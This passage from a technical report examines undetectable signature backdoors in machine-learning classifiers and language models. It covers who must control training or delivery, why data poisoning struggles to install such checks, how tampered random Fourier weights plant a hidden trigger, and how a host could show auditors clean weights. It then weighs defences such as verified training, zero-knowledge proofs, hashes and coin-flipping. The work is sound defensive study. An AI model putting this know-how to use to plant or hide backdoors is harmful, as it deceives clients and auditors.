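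"Sufficiently accurate" is a strict condition. The theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is one error in 2,304 inputs for trees that test three coordinates and one in about 38 million for trees that test ten. The condition seems stricter than necessary for yes-or-no labels. Changing the answers on a share q of inputs moves each weight by at most 2q, so an error rate of τ/12, or one error in 6,144 inputs for ten coordinates, should be low enough to find the right list.

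The defender's method can be much faster than the standard method of learning from random examples. With 1,024 input coordinates and trees of depth ten, the standard method takes on the order of 1,024¹⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The defender's running time grows only polynomially with the number of coordinates and 1/τ.

A client can check the model's accuracy on labelled examples, but usually has to assume that the true function has the required form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary for a defender limited to queries and labelled examples. If the true labels follow no pattern, the model's answer on one input gives no information about the label of another, and querying the model is no better than collecting examples. Even for patterned labels, no method of this kind can do better than training from scratch on every possible population of inputs. Loan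 applications aren't uniformly random, and nobody has shown that photographs can be classified by querying a model about unrelated photographs. In both of the report's main examples, a client would therefore have to use noise, pruning or distillation instead.

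## What the attacker must control

Noise, pruning and distillation all act on a program that may already contain the signature check. A client can also try to keep the check out, and how to do that depends on who can insert it. The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any finished classifier, so the attacker needs no training data and can leave the trained weights unchanged. The attacker must, however, be able to change the program that the client receives or the one that answers the client's queries. "Control of training" is shorthand for this ability, though control of the last step before delivery is enough.

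Suppose Snoogle trains the bank's loan program honestly, and a contractor then converts it to run on the bank's computers. The contractor can add the signature check during the conversion without Snoogle's knowledge. The contractor doesn't need the signing key, sk. An outsider can generate both keys, keep sk, and give the contractor only the verification key, vk, to build in. The contractor then can't use the backdoor or sell access to it.

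The attacker must also control the exact bits that reach the classifier. A customer who files an application electronically can do this. A sticker on a stop sign can't trigger the signature backdoor, because a camera's lowest bits vary from one picture to the next, so someone would have to edit the image file after the camera records it. Poisoned training data, by contrast, can produce backdoors that physical objects trigger.

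### Someone who can only poison the data

An attacker who can only add training examples can't attach a signature-checking circuit to the network. The network would have to learn the check from examples with and without valid signatures. Kaneko proved that a defender can learn any trigger condition that poisoned labels can install. This doesn't by itself rule out a signature check, because the theorem only covers recognising triggers, and a defender who learned the check would be no better able to forge signatures.

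For some schemes, an algorithm designed for the purpose can learn the check quickly. The ECDSA verifier calculates a point R from the signature (r, s), the hashed message e and the verification key Y. Someone who has a valid signature can solve the same equation for the key:

Y = (s·R − e·g)/r.

In the earlier example with 23 points (e = 7, r = 3, s = 5), two values of R match r: 13·g and its mirror image, 10·g. They give Y = 4·g and Y = 22·g respectively, and we could normally tell from a second signature which is right. Ed25519 prevents this calculation by hashing the verification key together with the message.

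Gradient descent follows small improvements, but a signature check rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects a random one. The best-studied function of this kind is the parity of some subset of the input bits. Solving linear equations reveals the subset after about as many examples as there are bits. Yet Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent with random noise fails on every parity of enough bits. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and ordinary random starting weights. Such a network can compute the parity of k bits with only k + 1 units, so the failure comes from the training.

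For a network with 1,000 units and 3,072 inputs, trained for a million steps with noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem covers every parity of at least 2,187 bits. A network that has learned nothing can score 0, and a perfect one scores −1. The bounds imply that after the million steps, the score is almost certainly still within 10⁻⁵² of 0.

Kaneko tested whether four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could learn a condition with a secret key. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. A list met the condition if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The training data included 10,000 lists that met the condition. The models were right 82–87% of the time on the lists they had trained on but only 50–51% of the time on new lists, no better than guessing, so they had memorised examples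 without finding the rule. When the condition depended on a single number in a secret position, accuracy on new lists was 86–94%.

It is an inference from these results that poisoning can't install a signature check. Verification involves long chains of modular arithmetic, so gradient descent should find it at least as hard as these examples, but neither work tested signatures. There are also two known ways around the difficulty with parity:

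- Shoshani and Shamir note that gradient descent can learn any parity if somebody contrives the architecture and starting weights so that the network solves the linear equations. An attacker who can choose those controls more than the data.
- Training examples can include intermediate results. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) give theoretical reasons why this helps transformers, the networks behind current language models. An example for a loan classifier contains only an application and a label, so it has no room for intermediate steps. Text for a language model does, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover text that spells out a calculation with vk.

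Poisoning remains a good way to plant simpler backdoors. Kaneko installed three published kinds of backdoor in language models, with triggers such as a grammatical pattern or a writing style. The models recognised new triggers with 79–90% accuracy. A defender with the same number of labelled examples did about as well, at 80–88%.

### Someone who delivers or serves the model

A company that trains, fine-tunes or packages a model can attach the check directly, as in the outsourced training that Ngo and colleagues study.

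If a company serves a model only through an online interface, the software that receives requests can run Verify and override the model's answer when a signature is valid, so the check doesn't have to be in the model. Kaneko's theorem does not cover such arrangements, because reconstructing what a network has learned does not defend against a check that runs outside it.

If the provider hosts the model, the client can only query it, so the proof of black-box undetectability applies directly. The provider can also add the signature check after an audit or remove it before one. If an auditor asks to see the weights, the provider can show a clean network.

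In a proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment to the model, which hides the weights but prevents the provider from changing them later. Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed model produced it. This would expose a signature check in the surrounding software, but not one inside the committed model h̃, because the proof would correctly show that h̃ produced the answer.

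Full proofs of this kind are slow, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) looks for proofs that take less computation. It argues in part that another model's weights can't reproduce many of a network's internal values if the two models' outputs differ significantly. For a client worried about signature backdoors, that condition may not hold, because h and h̃ agree on practically every input.

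### Checking what arrives

A client can fix the architecture in advance, accept only weights, and load them into its own program. This prevents the trainer from adding code or an extra circuit beside the classifier. The trainer would then have to build the signature check from units already in the architecture. That may be possible in a large network; Kaneko cites a construction by Andis Draguns and others for writing cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights.

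File hashes protect against fewer attackers. If Snoogle publishes the hash of its program, the bank can calculate the hash of the file it received and see whether anyone changed the program. This would expose the contractor if the bank checks the converted program against a conversion it trusts. But it wouldn't expose Snoogle, which would publish the hash of the backdoored program. A signed record of the model's origin has the same limit, because Snoogle can truthfully sign for a program it backdoored. The XZ backdoor came in official releases, so a matching hash would only have confirmed that users had the official file.

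The bank could also hire a second company to train its own model, and run both programs on every application. Snoogle's signature triggers only the check in Snoogle's program, so the other program gives its normal answer, and the bank's staff can review any disagreement. This requires no agreement on how to train the models. However, models without backdoors also disagree on borderline applications, and the comparison fails if one contractor packages both programs.

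If the client has specified the training completely, a second party can instead repeat it and compare the weights. The weights may differ slightly even when both parties are honest. Computers round the result of every addition, so two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can get different last digits. *Verde* (2025) avoids this with versions of common operations that produce identical bits on different processors. Several servers run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation within that step. The whole process takes at least twice as much computation as ordinary training, but less than ten times as much.

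*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tolerates small differences instead. It measures how far the gradients of honest runs diverge between processors. A committee then replays randomly chosen intervals of the provider's run and rejects the run if its gradients diverge by more than that. On one language model, this added 14.3% to the computation.

Replaying a sample of intervals is a weak test for a change that happens only once, since a committee that replays 10 of 100 intervals misses a single tampered one nine times out of ten. Always replaying the last interval wouldn't solve this, because the trainer could write the signature check into the weights earlier, and further training usually leaves it intact. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that the provider forfeits if caught, which deters a provider only if the backdoor is worth less than the expected loss.

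In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's computer keeps a signed record of every training step. The record includes a compressed fingerprint of the weights, so a trainer can't swap them unnoticed between steps. The system replays some steps to check that they followed the declared procedure. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't take apart or imitate the obfuscated program that signs the record, even though this program runs on the trainer's own computer.

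### Proving that the agreed training ran

A cryptographic proof of training shows that particular weights are the output of an agreed procedure on particular data. A zero-knowledge version does so without revealing the weights or the data. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use the following building blocks for fine-tuning language models:

1. The trainer commits to the values in the calculation, such as the data and the weights before and after each step.
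2. The trainer writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Some functions don't reduce to additions and multiplications. For these, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.
3. The verifier checks the equations at random points instead of repeating the whole calculation.

The last step uses the sumcheck protocol, which checks a long sum without adding up its terms. For example, suppose the trainer claims that f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab adds up to 11 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1.

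The trainer first adds up f(a, b) over b = 0 and b = 1 and sends the result, 5a + 3. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 8, and the verifier checks that they add up to 11. The verifier then picks a random value for a, say 4, where 5a + 3 equals 23. Next the trainer sends f(4, b), which is 7b + 8. Its values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 15, which add up to 23 as they should. The verifier then picks a random b, say 10, and confirms that f(4, 10) equals 7 × 10 + 8 = 78.

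A trainer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong line at the start. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier's random choice will almost certainly be a point where they differ. The trainer must then justify another false value, and the verifier catches it in the last check. A sum over 30 such variables has about a billion terms, but the protocol needs only 30 rounds. The commitments let the verifier check the final value without seeing the weights.

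Such a proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step, and often uses randomness. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by training only a small set of added weights, as Liao and colleagues also do. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives a proving time for the system by Liao and colleagues. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a proving time for Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves the full training of the image network VGG-11. The last column of the table assumes that a computer proves 10,000 steps one after another.

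| Training | Proving time per step | For 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Added weights only (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | 17 to 31 seconds | 2 to 4 days |
| Added weights only, 13-billion-parameter model (Liao and colleagues) | about 250 seconds | 29 days |
| All weights of VGG-11 (Kaizen) | about 15 minutes | 104 days |

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop checks the final proof in about 0.18 seconds.

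Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training the largest models by about 500,000. They propose a design in which the trainer commits to intermediate results during training and later proves only the steps that an auditor selects. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built it, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

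The bank may have an easier option, because lenders often use decision trees. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove that a model was trained correctly with XGBoost, a program that adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its tests include credit-default data. The proof follows every training example through the finished trees and shows that each branching rule was the best one available for those examples, which avoids repeating the training. It can handle the trees in parallel because all of them are known from the start. It succeeds only if the model is exactly what the training procedure would return, so it would fail for a model with a signature check attached.

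Liang and colleagues prove only the model's results, which avoids the computation needed to prove training. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. The main operations take 41–59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But a good score is not evidence against a signature backdoor, because h̃ scores the same as h on any test the auditor can devise. The proof does confirm that the scored model has the declared architecture, so an attacker would have to put the signature check in the weights or add it to the program afterwards.

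Even a full proof of training covers only the committed weights. The client must still make sure that the program it runs contains exactly those weights and nothing else, and a file hash can help with this.

### When the client buys expertise

All these methods compare what the trainer did with a procedure fixed in advance. In the system by Su and colleagues, the client publishes the starting model, the data, the training rules and the random choices. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) starts from a trusted hash of the initial model, plus a given dataset and settings. A client who lacks only computers can provide all this.

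The bank hired Snoogle because it didn't know how to train a loan classifier. If Snoogle writes the training procedure, it can add a final step that attaches a signature check. Snoogle can then run the procedure as written and give the bank a valid proof that it did so. Goldwasser and colleagues recognise this as the more serious limit of verified training and leave it to future work.

The bank could ask an independent expert to review the training procedure before training starts. A training program is usually much shorter than a list of weights, and a step that builds a verification circuit would be hard to justify. This works only if Snoogle discloses the procedure, and companies often treat theirs as a trade secret. The scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the training specification private and lets the trainer prove selected facts about the run. The trainer would have to prove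 that no circuits were added, which again requires someone to define what a clean model may contain.

### Tampering with the random numbers

Training procedures use random numbers, for example to choose the starting weights. A proof that the procedure ran correctly doesn't show where those numbers came from. This gap doesn't help an attacker attach a signature check, which requires changing the program. But in the other constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the honest procedure on honest data and tampers only with the randomness.

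One of them uses networks with random Fourier features. Unit j has a list of random weights gⱼ and a random offset bⱼ. For an input x, it outputs

cos(2π(⟨gⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ)),

where ⟨gⱼ, x⟩ is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the weights. Training decides only how much each unit counts towards the answer, and the label is the sign of the weighted total.

An honest trainer draws the weights gⱼ from a bell curve. The malicious trainer first chooses a secret vector bk and then draws weights for which ⟨gⱼ, bk⟩ is very close to a whole number plus ½. Adding bk to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn. For example, if the expression in the inner brackets was 0.1, the unit's output was about 0.81. Adding 3.5 makes the expression 3.6 and the output about −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign, so the total and the label do too.

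Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient detector can tell these weights from honestly generated ones, even if the trainer reveals all the random numbers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reports that statistical tests on the weights and outputs found no evidence of a difference. This result is consistent with the theorem but much weaker, because the tests are only a few of the possible detectors.

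It follows that the client can't make the random numbers safe by inspecting them. Liu and Sharma, for example, give the verifier the complete starting state of the training run, but the verifier would also need to know how the trainer drew it. Goldwasser and colleagues name three remedies:

- The client supplies the random numbers, as in the system by Su and colleagues.
- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
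- Several servers generate them together by coin-flipping, which works if at least one server is honest.

To flip coins with the bank, Snoogle chooses a random string, say 1011, and sends the bank a commitment to it. The bank replies with its own random string, say 0110. Snoogle then opens its commitment, and both parties combine the strings bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 1101. If the bank chose its string at random, the result is random whatever Snoogle chose. Without the commitment, Snoogle could wait for the bank's string and then pick its own to produce any result it liked. Snoogle might still refuse to open the commitment when it dislikes the outcome, so the bank should treat a refusal as cheating rather than start again.

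A training run can use billions of random numbers, but the parties need to agree on only one short string, because a pseudorandom generator can expand it into all the numbers the run needs.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The signature backdoors by Ngo and colleagues and by van Harskamp were built in the laboratory, and neither work reports one in a deployed model. Kaneko's comparison of cryptographic backdoors also lists research constructions rather than incidents. The closest real case described here is XZ Utils, whose attacker controlled the official releases, the kind of access that a signature backdoor in a classifier requires.

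A lack of reported backdoors of this kind would be weak evidence that none exist, especially in models behind an online interface, which clients can only query.
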